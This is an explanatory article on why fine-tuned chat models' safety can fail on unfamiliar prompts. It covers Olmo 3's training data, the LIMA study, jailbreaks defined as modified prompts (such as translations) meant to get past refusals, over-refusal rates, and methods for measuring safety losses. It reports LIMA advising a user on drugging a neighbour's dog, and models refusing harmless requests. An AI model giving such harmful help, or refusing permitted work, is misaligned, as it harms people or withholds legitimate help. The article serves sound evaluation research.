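# How fine-tuned chat models behave on prompts unlike their training data, and why their safety can fail there

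## What is a fine-tuned chat model, and when is a prompt out of distribution?

A fine-tuned chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a language model that its developers have trained further on example conversations so that it answers a user's message instead of merely continuing the text. This training also teaches the model to decline or redirect requests that could lead to harm. No training set includes every request people will send, so the model's usefulness and safety both depend on how well its training carries over to prompts unlike the examples. Usefulness and safety may not carry over equally well. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that stayed useful on unfamiliar kinds of task but was more likely to answer unsafely when a user's malicious intent was only implicit. Testing whether this pattern holds more widely requires knowing what data a model was trained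 on at each stage.

### The stages of training

Most developers keep their training data private, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives counts for each training stage. The figures below are for Olmo 3 Instruct, the variant that answers without writing out its reasoning first.

| Stage | What the model learns from | Amount |
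| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | Web pages (76%), scientific PDFs (14%), code (7%), some mathematics and encyclopaedia text | 5.93 trillion tokens, 3.87 billion documents |
| Midtraining | Selected mathematics, code, question-and-answer text and some instructions | 100 billion tokens |
| Instruction tuning | Prompts, each with a good response | 2,152,112 prompts, of which 110,295 concern safety |
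| Preference training | Prompts, each with a better and a worse response | 259,922 prompts, of which 26,671 concern safety |

In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training process adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the correct token more probable. This stage uses over 90% of the computing and provides nearly all the variety in the training data. Olmo's developers sorted the web pages alone into 24 broad topics. Midtraining is a shorter round of the same process on better text. Olmo's midtraining data already include some instructions, so there is no sharp boundary between midtraining and the next stage.

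Instruction tuning trains the model to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but on examples that pair an instruction or question with a response worth imitating. Olmo's instruction-tuning set includes about 300,000 prompts that real users sent to chatbots, along with many examples of coding, mathematics, logic puzzles and tool use.

In the classic form of training from human preferences, people choose between two responses to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chat model learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Olmo's developers instead use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the second model and directly raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. The preferences now don't always come from people. In many of Olmo's pairs, the response from a 32-billion-parameter model is treated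 as better than the response from a model about a fiftieth of that size, and nobody compares the two. A final round of reinforcement learning then rewards the chat model mainly on tasks whose answers a program can check.

Safety prompts make up about 5% of Olmo's instruction-tuning prompts and 10% of its preference prompts. Other developers use very different proportions. The *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for European Portuguese whose two safety sets make up about 0.7% of the fine-tuning tokens. Zhou and colleagues included 13 safety examples in a set of 1,000.

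All of this involves far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the Olmo 3 family used 45 billion tokens in all the stages after midtraining, less than 1% of the number used in pretraining. The share is even smaller for SmolLM3, another open model, which used 37.5 billion unique tokens after more than 11 trillion in the earlier stages.

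### Familiar to one training set, new to another

An out-of-distribution prompt is one that differs in some stated respect from the prompts in a given training set. One can treat a training set as a sample from a probability distribution over prompts x and responses y, which factors as p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x). The first factor describes which prompts turn up, and the second describes what counts as the right response to each. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of 449 papers, uses the term covariate shift for the case in which p(x) changes between training and test while p(y|x) stays the same. Most safety tests on unfamiliar prompts are meant to be of this kind, with a harmful request in a new form that the model should still decline. If a developer changes the rules about what to decline, p(y|x) changes instead, and a model that follows the old rules has learned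 a different rule rather than failed to generalise.

The review also classifies experiments by whether the shift lies between pretraining and fine-tuning data, between fine-tuning and test data, between pretraining and test data, or at several of these points. A prompt can therefore resemble the data from one training stage but not the other.

A harmless request such as "Write an entry for a Victorian seed catalogue on how to kill the weeds in a gravel path" can be unlike a model's fine-tuning data even if its subject and style are familiar from pretraining. Olmo's pretraining data almost certainly include many pages about weeds and a fair amount of old-fashioned advertising prose. Its instruction-tuning set probably has gardening questions and requests for pastiche, but probably few or none that combine the two. The safety examples are even less like this prompt. They are mostly requests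 that the model should decline, plus some that only look bad, and are unlikely to include a seed catalogue. They probably share only the phrase "how to kill" with the prompt, and a model that has learned to react to that phrase may refuse to help with the weeds.

A prompt can also be less familiar in pretraining than in later training. Olmo's developers kept only web pages that contained English text, so the same request in Swahili would be unusual in pretraining, but the instruction-tuning set has 99,987 prompts from Aya, a multilingual collection. For most topics and formats, though, pretraining data is by far the broadest of the sets. This makes possible a failure that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) named mismatched generalisation in *Jailbroken*, in which a model's abilities extend to a kind of input but its safety training does not.

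Showing that a prompt is out of distribution takes some work, and the clearest demonstrations come from toy models. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) took a collection of simple machine-written stories, which should contain no misspellings, and put one typo into each of a chosen share of the words. A model trained from scratch on the original stories has been trained on essentially no typos, so we know exactly how the altered stories differ from its training data. Nobody can specify the difference this exactly for a model trained on much of the web.

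For larger models, a practical alternative is to name a property and search the fine-tuning data for it. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) used a language model to check samples of training conversations for the property that was supposed to make each test set new, such as an assistant deceiving the user about an error. The model usually flagged under 1% of the conversations, and most of those flags were mistakes. Outsiders can't run this check on a closed commercial model. The 2022 review calls such cases "assumed shift" and found that they were becoming more common. Many claims about how ChatGPT or Claude behaves "out of distribution" assume that the prompts are unlike the training data, which is often a reasonable assumption.

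### Ways for a prompt to be unfamiliar

Researchers have tested several kinds of difference, and a real prompt can easily combine three or four of them.

- The task format is new: a model tuned on questions and letters has to write a stand-up routine. Zhou and colleagues judged familiarity by format.
- The phrasing is unusual, with dialect, slang or spelling mistakes.
- The language is one that the fine-tuning data barely cover. Culture often changes along with it, since a local slur or extremist group may appear in no English safety set.
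- The topic is new, for instance a law that came into force after the developers collected their data.
- The prompt is much longer than the training examples, as when a user pastes in a whole contract.
- The setting changes from chat to an agent task, in which the model calls software tools and acts on what they return. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists tools among the shifts that language models face, and notes that a model can look robust on a benchmark resembling its pretraining data and still fail when the interaction protocol changes.
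- The user implies a harmful purpose instead of stating it. Someone asks at what times a named neighbour leaves the house, and the earlier messages make clear that the two are in a bitter feud.

Unlike the other cases, a prompt with implied intent can look ordinary. The neighbour question contains no strange words, and by most surface measures it is close to thousands of harmless prompts that the model has learned to answer. But the safety examples may not include innocently worded prompts that the model should decline.

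A model does not always do worse on prompts that are out of distribution. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) translated 200 harmful English requests into 60 languages. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct answered none of the English requests unsafely, but it answered 13.7% of the translations unsafely. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 13.0% in English to 5.3% in translation.

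### Ordinary unfamiliarity and deliberate attack

Prompts often become unfamiliar without anyone intending it, because users change. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied this using the English queries in WildChat, a collection of a million real chatbot queries. They fine-tuned three base models on prompts from one period, group of users or place and tested them on prompts from another. They compared each model with an "oracle", the same base model tuned on an equal amount of data from the test setting. GPT-4o judged the responses and preferred the oracle's in 73% of comparisons on average, and in 88% when the shift was between groups of users. This suggests that ordinary changes in who is asking can affect general quality, at least for models of 7 to 14 billion parameters tuned on fairly narrow data. The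 percentages do not measure how far quality fell, since even two equally good models would each lose about half of the comparisons that were not ties.

In a deliberate attack, someone modifies a prompt because the model refused it or they expect it to. Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a prompt P, which the model has been trained to refuse, by submitting a modified prompt P′. The same Swahili text could therefore come from an ordinary user who speaks Swahili or from an attacker who translated a request because the English version failed.

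The distinction matters most when interpreting failure rates. An attacker can keep adjusting P′ based on earlier replies and needs only one success, so a success rate under attack is close to a worst case over many attempts. A failure rate on prompts that nobody has tuned against the model is an average. Neither rate can substitute for the other, because a model with a low average failure rate can still have an attack success rate near 100%.

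### Two meanings of "small"

The "less" in *LIMA* ("Less Is More for Alignment") refers to fine-tuning data. Its model had 65 billion parameters but was fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples. *Instella* (2025) describes a model with 3 billion parameters fine-tuned on 2.3 million pairs of instructions and responses. "Small fine-tuned models" could therefore mean models with few parameters or models fine-tuned on little data, and a finding about one kind is weak evidence about the other.

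Small data sets and small parameter counts also call for different experiments. To learn what a small data set does, researchers can hold the model fixed and vary the examples. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) did this in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, adding between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to the same 20,000 general instructions. To learn what a small parameter count does, researchers would need models of several sizes trained on the same data with the same method. Comparisons between published models seldom meet that condition, because a developer's small and large models often differ in their data as well.

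### Unsafe responses and over-refusals

An unsafe response gives the harmful help that a request asks for, and the unsafe response rate is the share of harmful requests that receive such a response. Many papers call this rate the attack success rate, even when there is no attack. A list of hazards defines what counts as harmful. *AILuminate* (2025), an industry benchmark for general-purpose chatbots, has 12 hazard categories in three classes: physical, nonphysical (such as psychological or economic damage), and contextual (dependent on the situation).

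A model can fail to refuse an unsafe prompt without producing anything harmful. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), an automated judge labelled refusal and harm separately for a model that had only been pretrained. When the model did not refuse an unsafe prompt, the judge marked 62% of its responses as harmful. The rest were presumably evasive, confused or innocuous. A study that counts every non-refusal as unsafe would overestimate the rate of harmful responses, and the error could well grow on unfamiliar prompts, which a model is more likely to misunderstand. Wei and colleagues avoid part of this problem by labelling off-topic replies separately as "unclear", though they do not check whether on-topic answers are accurate.

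Over-refusal is the opposite error, declining a harmless request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) links it to superficial resemblance to harmful requests, as in the routine computing question "How to kill a python process". *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) defines it more broadly, as refusing any benign task, however sensitive the text involved. By that definition, a model that won't translate a hateful leaflet for a historian is over-refusing, although the translation itself might count as toxic output under a stricter safety test.

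The unsafe response rate should be reported with the over-refusal rate, since a model that refused everything would never give an unsafe response. In the translated tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-27B both had an unsafe response rate of 0.4%, but GPT-OSS refused 31.8% of the matched harmless prompts, while Qwen refused 3.5%. These over-refusal rates are probably somewhat high, because safety experts fluent in the languages reviewed a sample of the prompts and agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, compared with 91% of the "harmful" ones.

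## What did the LIMA study find on unfamiliar and unsafe prompts?

By early 2023, developers were fine-tuning chat models on instruction sets with millions of examples and on preferences gathered over millions of interactions with human annotators. Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Meta AI, suspected a model could perform well with far less data. They fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a model that had only been pretrained, on 1,000 examples without reinforcement learning and called the result LIMA.

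The experiment was based on the paper's Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment (the paper's term for the later training) teaches the model which formats to use with users. If so, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a good model. The model should also cope with tasks missing from those examples, since the examples were never the source of its abilities.

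The hypothesis's implications for safety are less clear. A pretrained model may well have learned that poisoning a pet is cruel, but developers decide which requests a chat model should decline, and the model still has to learn what they decided. A dozen demonstrations might be enough if declining is just another format, but that seems like very few if the model has to learn to distinguish requests it should answer from requests it should decline.

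### The examples and the test

Three quarters of the training examples came from community websites: 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote 200 more and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wanted varied prompts with answers in one consistent style. Thirteen of the prompts were toxic or malicious to some degree, and the researchers answered these with responses that partly or fully refused and explained why.

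The test set had 300 prompts. Seventy came from Reddit, and a second group of the paper's authors wrote the other 230. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups had been in significant contact before writing their prompts. The test prompts are therefore probably somewhat closer to the training data than strangers' prompts would have been.

Crowd workers rated LIMA's response as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human preferences. Even with ties counted in LIMA's favour, these results were surprising for a model with so little fine-tuning. LIMA also tended to beat a version of the same LLaMA model tuned on 52,000 examples. In side experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve ChatGPT's grades of the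 responses, but filtering the examples for quality raised the grades by half a point on a six-point scale.

### Quality on unfamiliar tasks

The researchers also manually graded LIMA's responses to 50 random test prompts, because comparisons with other models don't show how often it failed. Six responses failed to meet the prompt's requirements, 19 passed and 25 were excellent.

For 43 of these prompts, the training set had an example with a somewhat related format, such as advice or letter writing. The other seven had no such example. Zhou and colleagues added 13 more prompts without a related example. Of the 20 responses to these unfamiliar prompts, 4 failed (20%), 7 passed (35%) and 9 were excellent (45%). The prompts included requests for a stand-up routine about an electricity company in the style of George Carlin and for a pizza order. LIMA's response to the pizza request explained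 how to order, with a placeholder where the link should have been, and stated that LIMA could not place the order itself. The researchers concluded that the model generalises well.

The seven unfamiliar prompts from the original 50 are also among the 20. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many of the six failures were on those seven, but it can be at most four, because LIMA failed on only four of the 20. It therefore failed on between two and six of the 43 familiar prompts, or 5% to 14%, compared with 20% of the unfamiliar ones. LIMA may do somewhat worse on unfamiliar formats, but a few more or fewer failures would eliminate the difference.

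LIMA did much worse in a second test, which used longer conversations. It had been trained only on single exchanges, so conversations with several turns were new to it. In 10 live conversations, it failed on 15 of 42 turns, and in 6 of the 10 it stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. After retraining with 30 example dialogues added, the model failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%.

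Zhou and colleagues read this improvement as support for their hypothesis, because 30 dialogues can hardly teach a model to converse from scratch. Their inference about where the ability came from seems right to me.

But the original model's failures also show that general quality can drop sharply on an unfamiliar kind of input, so LIMA's failures to generalise were not limited to safety.

### Safety on sensitive prompts

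Thirty of the 300 test prompts were potentially sensitive, and LIMA responded safely to 24 of them (80%). Of those 30, 10 had malicious intent, and LIMA responded safely to only 6 of these, so it must have responded safely to 18 of the other 20.

LIMA refused outright to give a celebrity's address. Zhou and colleagues report that it was more likely to respond unsafely when the malicious intent was implicit, but they give no separate counts for implicit and explicit intent. The study's best-known safety finding thus rests on a handful of prompts. In the one they print, a user complains that a neighbour's dog keeps waking the baby, and plans to slip something into the dog's food that "will look natural". LIMA recommends a common medicine and explains how to give it, and mentions the local animal control officer only afterwards.

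This prompt asks for advice, a format the training examples covered, so it counts as familiar by the criterion Zhou and colleagues used to assess quality.

The researchers reported no safety results for the other chatbots or for LLaMA before fine-tuning, so it is hard to tell whether 80% was good for 2023 or whether the 13 safety examples had any effect. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on the second question. They tested Llama 2 models with and without LIMA-style tuning on AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests. The tuning raised the rate of harmful responses from 66% to 84% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 80% to 82% in the 13-billion one, probably because a tuned model follows all instructions better, including harmful ones. These models are much smaller than the original LIMA,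 so the result doesn't show that its 13 refusals were useless, but it gives little reason to expect much from them. Bianchi and colleagues had more success with larger numbers of safety examples.

### How much the samples can support

With samples this small, the uncertainty around each percentage is large. The usual textbook interval for a proportion tends to understate it, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed with simulated tests. Even with 100 questions, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. When a model gets every question right, the textbook interval shrinks to nothing, as if there were no uncertainty at all. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for an observed proportion p in N trials is

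(p + z²/2N ± (z/2N) · √(4Np(1 − p) + z²)) / (1 + z²/N),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For LIMA's 4 failures on 20 unfamiliar prompts, p is 0.2 and the formula gives 0.248 ± 0.168, or about 8% to 42%. The same calculation for the other results gives:

| Result | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failures on random test prompts | 6 of 50 | 12% | 6–24% |
| Failures on unfamiliar formats | 4 of 20 | 20% | 8–42% |
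| Safe responses to all sensitive prompts | 24 of 30 | 80% | 63–90% |
| Safe responses to prompts with malicious intent | 6 of 10 | 60% | 31–83% |
| Safe responses to the other sensitive prompts | 18 of 20 | 90% | 70–97% |

LIMA's quality results are consistent with no loss of quality on unfamiliar formats or with a failure rate several times higher than usual. The safety results for malicious prompts are even less precise. LIMA's true rate of safe responses to these prompts could be anywhere from about a third to more than four fifths.

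These figures are weak evidence of a gap between LIMA's safety and its quality. LIMA handled 16 of 20 unfamiliar prompts adequately and 6 of 10 malicious prompts safely, but if the two underlying rates were equal, chance alone would produce a shortfall at least this large about 23% of the time (one-sided Fisher's exact test). When all 30 sensitive prompts are counted, not just the 10 malicious ones, the safety rate is 80%, the same as the rate of adequate responses to unfamiliar prompts.

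The intervals also account only for chance variation in which prompts were chosen. The researchers wrote most of the prompts from their own and their friends' interests, generated one response to each with some randomness, and graded the responses themselves. They note that an unlucky sample can produce a weak response. For the conversations, an interval that treated the 42 turns as independent would be too narrow, because one bad turn can make the next one worse.

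LIMA's results don't show whether safety fell on unfamiliar prompts, because there is no separate safety rate for familiar ones. Zhou and colleagues chose the safety prompts because they were sensitive, not because they were unlike the training data. More prompts would narrow the intervals but still wouldn't allow this comparison.

The amount of training differs too, with 13 safety examples against 987 others. The same results could come from a model that had learned too little about safety to be reliable on any prompt, or from one that was reliably safe on familiar prompts but failed to generalise. But 13 examples are not obviously too few, since in another of the researchers' experiments, as few as six could determine whether LIMA was able to write text with a complex structure. The study gives a reason to suspect a safety–quality gap but does not measure one.

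### What became of the hypothesis

The broader hypothesis has had a mixed reception. For *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing amounts of data for mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. In mathematics and multi-step reasoning, about 100 examples were enough to fix most errors of style and format, but reasoning errors kept falling with more data. The researchers called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

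They also found that preference judgments, which the main LIMA evaluation used, can favor a less competent model. Llama 3 8B tuned on the LIMA examples solved 14.7% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark, while the same model tuned on 1,000 mathematics examples solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, as the judge, preferred the LIMA-tuned model's answer 84.4% of the time and the mathematics-tuned model's answer 0.24% of the time. LIMA's win rates against GPT-4 and Bard may therefore reflect its style more than its competence. The hand grading of 50 responses is less prone to this problem, though people can also be swayed by a fluent answer.

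Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about post-training (all the training after pretraining), called the hypothesis wrong in a 2025 Interconnects essay, *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. He agrees that post-training largely draws out what is already in the pretrained model, and points out that reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics problems can beat supervised training on millions of samples. He objects mostly to the word "superficial", because the changes post-training produces, such as long written reasoning that raises scores on many benchmarks, go well beyond style.

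Part of the disagreement comes from vague terms. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* replaces them with a measurable quantity. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with parameters θ, the task's complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target with the model's help:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }.

The program includes whatever it adds to the model, such as a prompt, training examples or new parameters. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many otherwise complex tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, but any program that works gives an upper limit. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the pretrained Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. No pretrained model in the study had scored above 29.6% unaided.

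This version can accommodate the results of Raghavendra and colleagues, since a little information may produce most of a model's improvement while the last few points of performance require much more. It can do so partly because it doesn't specify how short a program must be to count as superficial. The experiments cover mathematics, translation and instruction following, but not safety.

The evidence that fine-tuning makes only a superficial change is stronger for safety, at least on familiar requests. Chen and colleagues froze nearly all of a pretrained Llama 2 model and trained only an adjustment to its final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a choice of next token. They trained this adjustment to imitate the fully fine-tuned chat model. It recovered on average 58% of the chat model's gain in mathematics but all of its gain in safety, cutting harmful responses on AdvBench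 to zero. However, the training questions included 421 from AdvBench. The result therefore shows that a shallow change can produce refusals to a familiar kind of harmful request, but not how such a change would handle a less familiar one, such as the request about the neighbour's dog.

Some researchers have since built narrower hypotheses about safety on the original one. *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* treats safety training as teaching a model an implicit choice between fulfilling and refusing a request, and proposes that a few components are enough to support that choice. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), researchers switched off neurons critical for reasoning. The model reasoned much worse but its safety behaviour hardly changed, which they took as evidence that this behaviour did not depend on real reasoning. That fits the idea of a shallow choice, although a mechanism separate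 from reasoning can still work on a wide range of prompts.

Other work uses the hypothesis mainly as a starting point. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites it alongside findings that fine-tuning mostly changes the first few tokens of a response and words that mark style. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) drew on it to study how response style affects safety.

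## How can a loss of safety be compared with a loss of quality?

A proper test of the safety–quality gap needs four measurements of one model: its general quality and its unsafe response rate, each before and after the same change. The LIMA study had no "before" for safety. The change can be to the prompts, as when researchers translate a set of requests, or to the model, as when they fine-tune it again. If q₀ and q₁ are the quality scores before and after, and u₀ and u₁ are the unsafe response rates, then

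loss of quality: Δq = q₀ − q₁

loss of safety: Δu = u₁ − u₀

Both are positive when the model gets worse. The simplest measure of the gap is Δu − Δq.

The questions should be the same before and after, because questions differ so much in difficulty. *The Price of Safety* (2026), which measures how much certain defences for AI agents interfere with harmless tasks, gives an example. Without any defence, accuracy ranged from 48.5% to 80.0% across conversations, and the standard deviation of 11.5 points was more than twice the largest effect of any defence. Comparing different questions would have buried effects of a few points. The researchers instead scored each question 1 or 0 under both conditions and averaged the differences:

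Δ = (1/N) · Σ (scoreᵢ after − scoreᵢ before).

The same method works for harmful requests, as long as the new version of each request still asks for the same thing.

### Points, ratios and log-odds

A percentage point on a knowledge test is not the same as a percentage point on a harm test. On a test with four options per question, a model that has lost all its knowledge still scores about 25% by guessing, whereas an unsafe response rate can rise to 100%. The size of a change also depends on which questions the test includes. A shift might have no effect on openly criminal requests but a large effect on borderline ones.

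The scoring rule matters just as much. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested 13 open models with every pairing of prompts and scorers from five safety benchmarks. For the same set of responses to prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, the average unsafe response rate was 97% with that benchmark's own scorer, about 45% with a second and about 12% with a third.

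Even when all four measurements are accurate, the conclusion can depend on the arithmetic. Suppose that a shift has these effects on a model:

| | Before | After | Change in points | Ratio | Change in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers | 30% | 40% | +10 | 1.33 | +0.44 |
| Unsafe responses | 2% | 8% | +6 | 4.00 | +1.45 |

Correct answers fell from 70 to 60 per hundred and safe responses from 98 to 92, so quality fell further in percentage points. Relative changes give opposite results depending on whether we count failures or successes. Unsafe responses quadrupled, from 2 to 8 per hundred, while wrong answers rose by only a third, from 30 to 40. But correct answers fell by 14%, and safe responses by only 6%.

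Log-odds avoid this reversal. The log-odds of a rate p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and counting failures instead of successes changes only the sign. On this scale, safety fell further than quality in the example.

A model that already answers most harmful requests can seem to withstand a shift only because it had little safety left to lose. The same change in log-odds that raises a rate from 2% to 8% would raise the ForbiddenQuestions figure from 97.4% to only 99.4%. With that scorer, no shift could raise the average by more than 2.6 percentage points.

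There is some empirical support for log-odds from research on image classifiers. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) plots many models' accuracy on unfamiliar images against their accuracy on familiar ones. For two pairs of test sets, a straight line explained 98% of the variation in percentage points and almost all of it in log-odds. Such a line can also serve as a baseline. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) describes a measure that subtracts the accuracy the line predicts from the accuracy a model actually achieves:

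effective robustness = unfamiliar accuracy − expit(w · logit(familiar accuracy) + b).

Here logit converts a rate to log-odds, expit converts log-odds back to a rate, and w and b come from fitting the line to baseline models. A similar baseline for safety would show whether a model loses more safety than others that started out equally safe.

But log-odds exaggerate tiny changes near 0% and 100%. If a model gives one unsafe response in 500 before a shift and two after, the change in log-odds is as large as a rise from 50% to 67%, although the extra response could easily be due to chance. At 0%, the log-odds are minus infinity.

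Medical researchers face a similar choice when they ask whether one treatment changes the effect of another. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives separate formulas for differences, risk ratios and odds ratios. The difference formula, p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀, has the same form as Δu − Δq if we measure quality by the rate of wrong answers. *Distributional interaction* describes the right scale as controversial in epidemiology and finds the case for differences persuasive. For safety, differences have the advantage of counting cases. Six more unsafe responses per hundred harmful requests is the same amount of extra harmful help whatever the starting rate. Comparing safety with quality is harder than the medical comparison, though, because unsafe responses and wrong answers are different outcomes, while the four rates in a trial all count the same one.

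Researchers should report all four rates and treat a gap as well supported only if it appears in both percentage points and log-odds. They can also choose test questions so that wrong answers and unsafe responses start at the same rate. Whichever rate ends higher has risen more on all three scales, though the result still depends on which questions they chose.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

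Few researchers can afford to have people read every response, so most use an automated judge, a model that labels each response as safe or unsafe. A judge's sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe responses that it labels unsafe. Its specificity is the share of truly safe responses that it labels safe. The rate it reports will on average be

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

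The first term is the unsafe responses that the judge catches, and the second is the safe responses that it flags by mistake. Rearranging gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978. For a judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95, an observed unsafe rate of 10% becomes 0.05 / 0.85, or about 6%, and an observed 60% becomes 0.55 / 0.85, or about 65%. This judge's two kinds of mistake cancel out when one third of responses are truly unsafe. Below that, it wrongly flags more safe responses than it misses unsafe ones, so the observed rate is too high. Above it, the judge misses more than it wrongly flags, so the observed rate is too low.

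If the judge's error rates stay constant, they multiply the measured size of every rise by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which here is 0.85. A knowledge test with an answer key has almost no such error, so an uncorrected comparison tends to understate the loss of safety relative to the loss of quality. Ratios are distorted more, since a true fourfold rise from 1% to 4% would appear as a rise from 5.9% to 8.4%, or about 1.4 times.

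Some judges in use are much less accurate than this one. The judging system in the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) missed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. With those error rates, it would report an unsafe response rate of 38% for a model that never responded unsafely, and would measure any true rise in that rate at less than half its size. The system still had the best balance of errors among the candidate systems, and responses to jailbreak prompts are unusually hard to judge, even for trained people. The paper advises against treating the benchmark's unsafe response rates as precise.

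The correction adds uncertainty, because researchers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from responses that people have labelled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the result becomes unstable when the denominator is small. The margin can be wide even with a good judge. Suppose a judge flags 10% of 500 responses, and researchers estimated its sensitivity as 0.90 and its specificity as 0.95 from 100 unsafe and 100 safe examples. The formula from Lee and colleagues then gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 11% for the true rate. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about the specificity, so labelling more safe responses would narrow it most.

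The correction also fails if the judge makes more mistakes on the new prompts than on the old ones. Suppose a model's true unsafe response rate stays at 6%, but the judge's specificity drops from 0.95 to 0.85 because the responses to the new prompts look strange. The observed rate would rise from 10% to nearly 20%.

There is good evidence that judges do worse on unusual material. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on responses to Chinese requests, both in their original form and after 21 kinds of rewriting. Two kinds of rewriting reduced the share of unsafe responses that each judge caught.

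*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes an audit of four automated judges against 6,642 human labels. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, accuracy was often close to 50%. It varied with the attack and the model that wrote the responses, and smaller models' responses were slightly harder to judge. The judges are probably more accurate in ordinary use, because the labellers saw only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful. This excluded most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify.

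By contrast, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 responses. A judge's accuracy in one study is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy in another, and researchers should check the judge against human labels before and after the shift.

### Variation from one run to the next

Even an accurate judge can produce unstable results if the model is unstable. For *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two general instruction sets, Dolly and Alpaca, using 14,624 examples from each with safety-related questions removed. They trained every combination of model and data five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. Each run had five epochs (passes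 through the data), and they saved the model after each one. They then gave the models the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, and an automated judge estimated the share that each model fulfilled.

That share rose substantially in every case. But in the most extreme case, Llama after four epochs on Dolly, it was 73% with one seed and 82% with another, so someone who trained a single model could have got either figure. A fine-tuned model's score also tended to vary more than the original's when the researchers repeated the test on the same model. In a study of this kind, a five-point loss of safety from one run could be noise.

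Fraser and colleagues also had Llama answer the training questions and fine-tuned it on its own answers. This did much less damage to safety, which suggests that new content or formats in the data matter more than the mechanics of fine-tuning. GPT-4o-mini was an exception to the main result, since it fulfilled fewer unsafe requests after fine-tuning through OpenAI's interface. The researchers suspect OpenAI applies additional safeguards there.

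Randomness in a model's responses adds to the problem. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that testing each prompt once misclassified 7.6% of prompts, and recommends at least three responses per prompt. Studies of fine-tuning also need several training runs, because repeating the test on one model cannot show how much the training seed matters.

Rankings of fine-tuned models can be unstable too. When Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked their 13 models by safety, a model its developers had tuned for finance moved across nine places depending on the prompts and scorer. Changing the scorer usually affected the rate of unsafe responses more than changing the prompts did, but the difference was clear for only some models.

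### When a weak model looks safe

A model may fail to give harmful help because it refuses or because it can't give any. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts a response as a successful attack only if it shows that the model understood the harmful request and answers it completely. By this standard, smaller models sometimes appeared safer than larger ones because they couldn't follow complicated prompts and wrote off-topic or incoherent responses. If a shift confuses a model, its unsafe response rate may fall along with its quality, and the safety–quality gap will look smaller than it is, or even negative.

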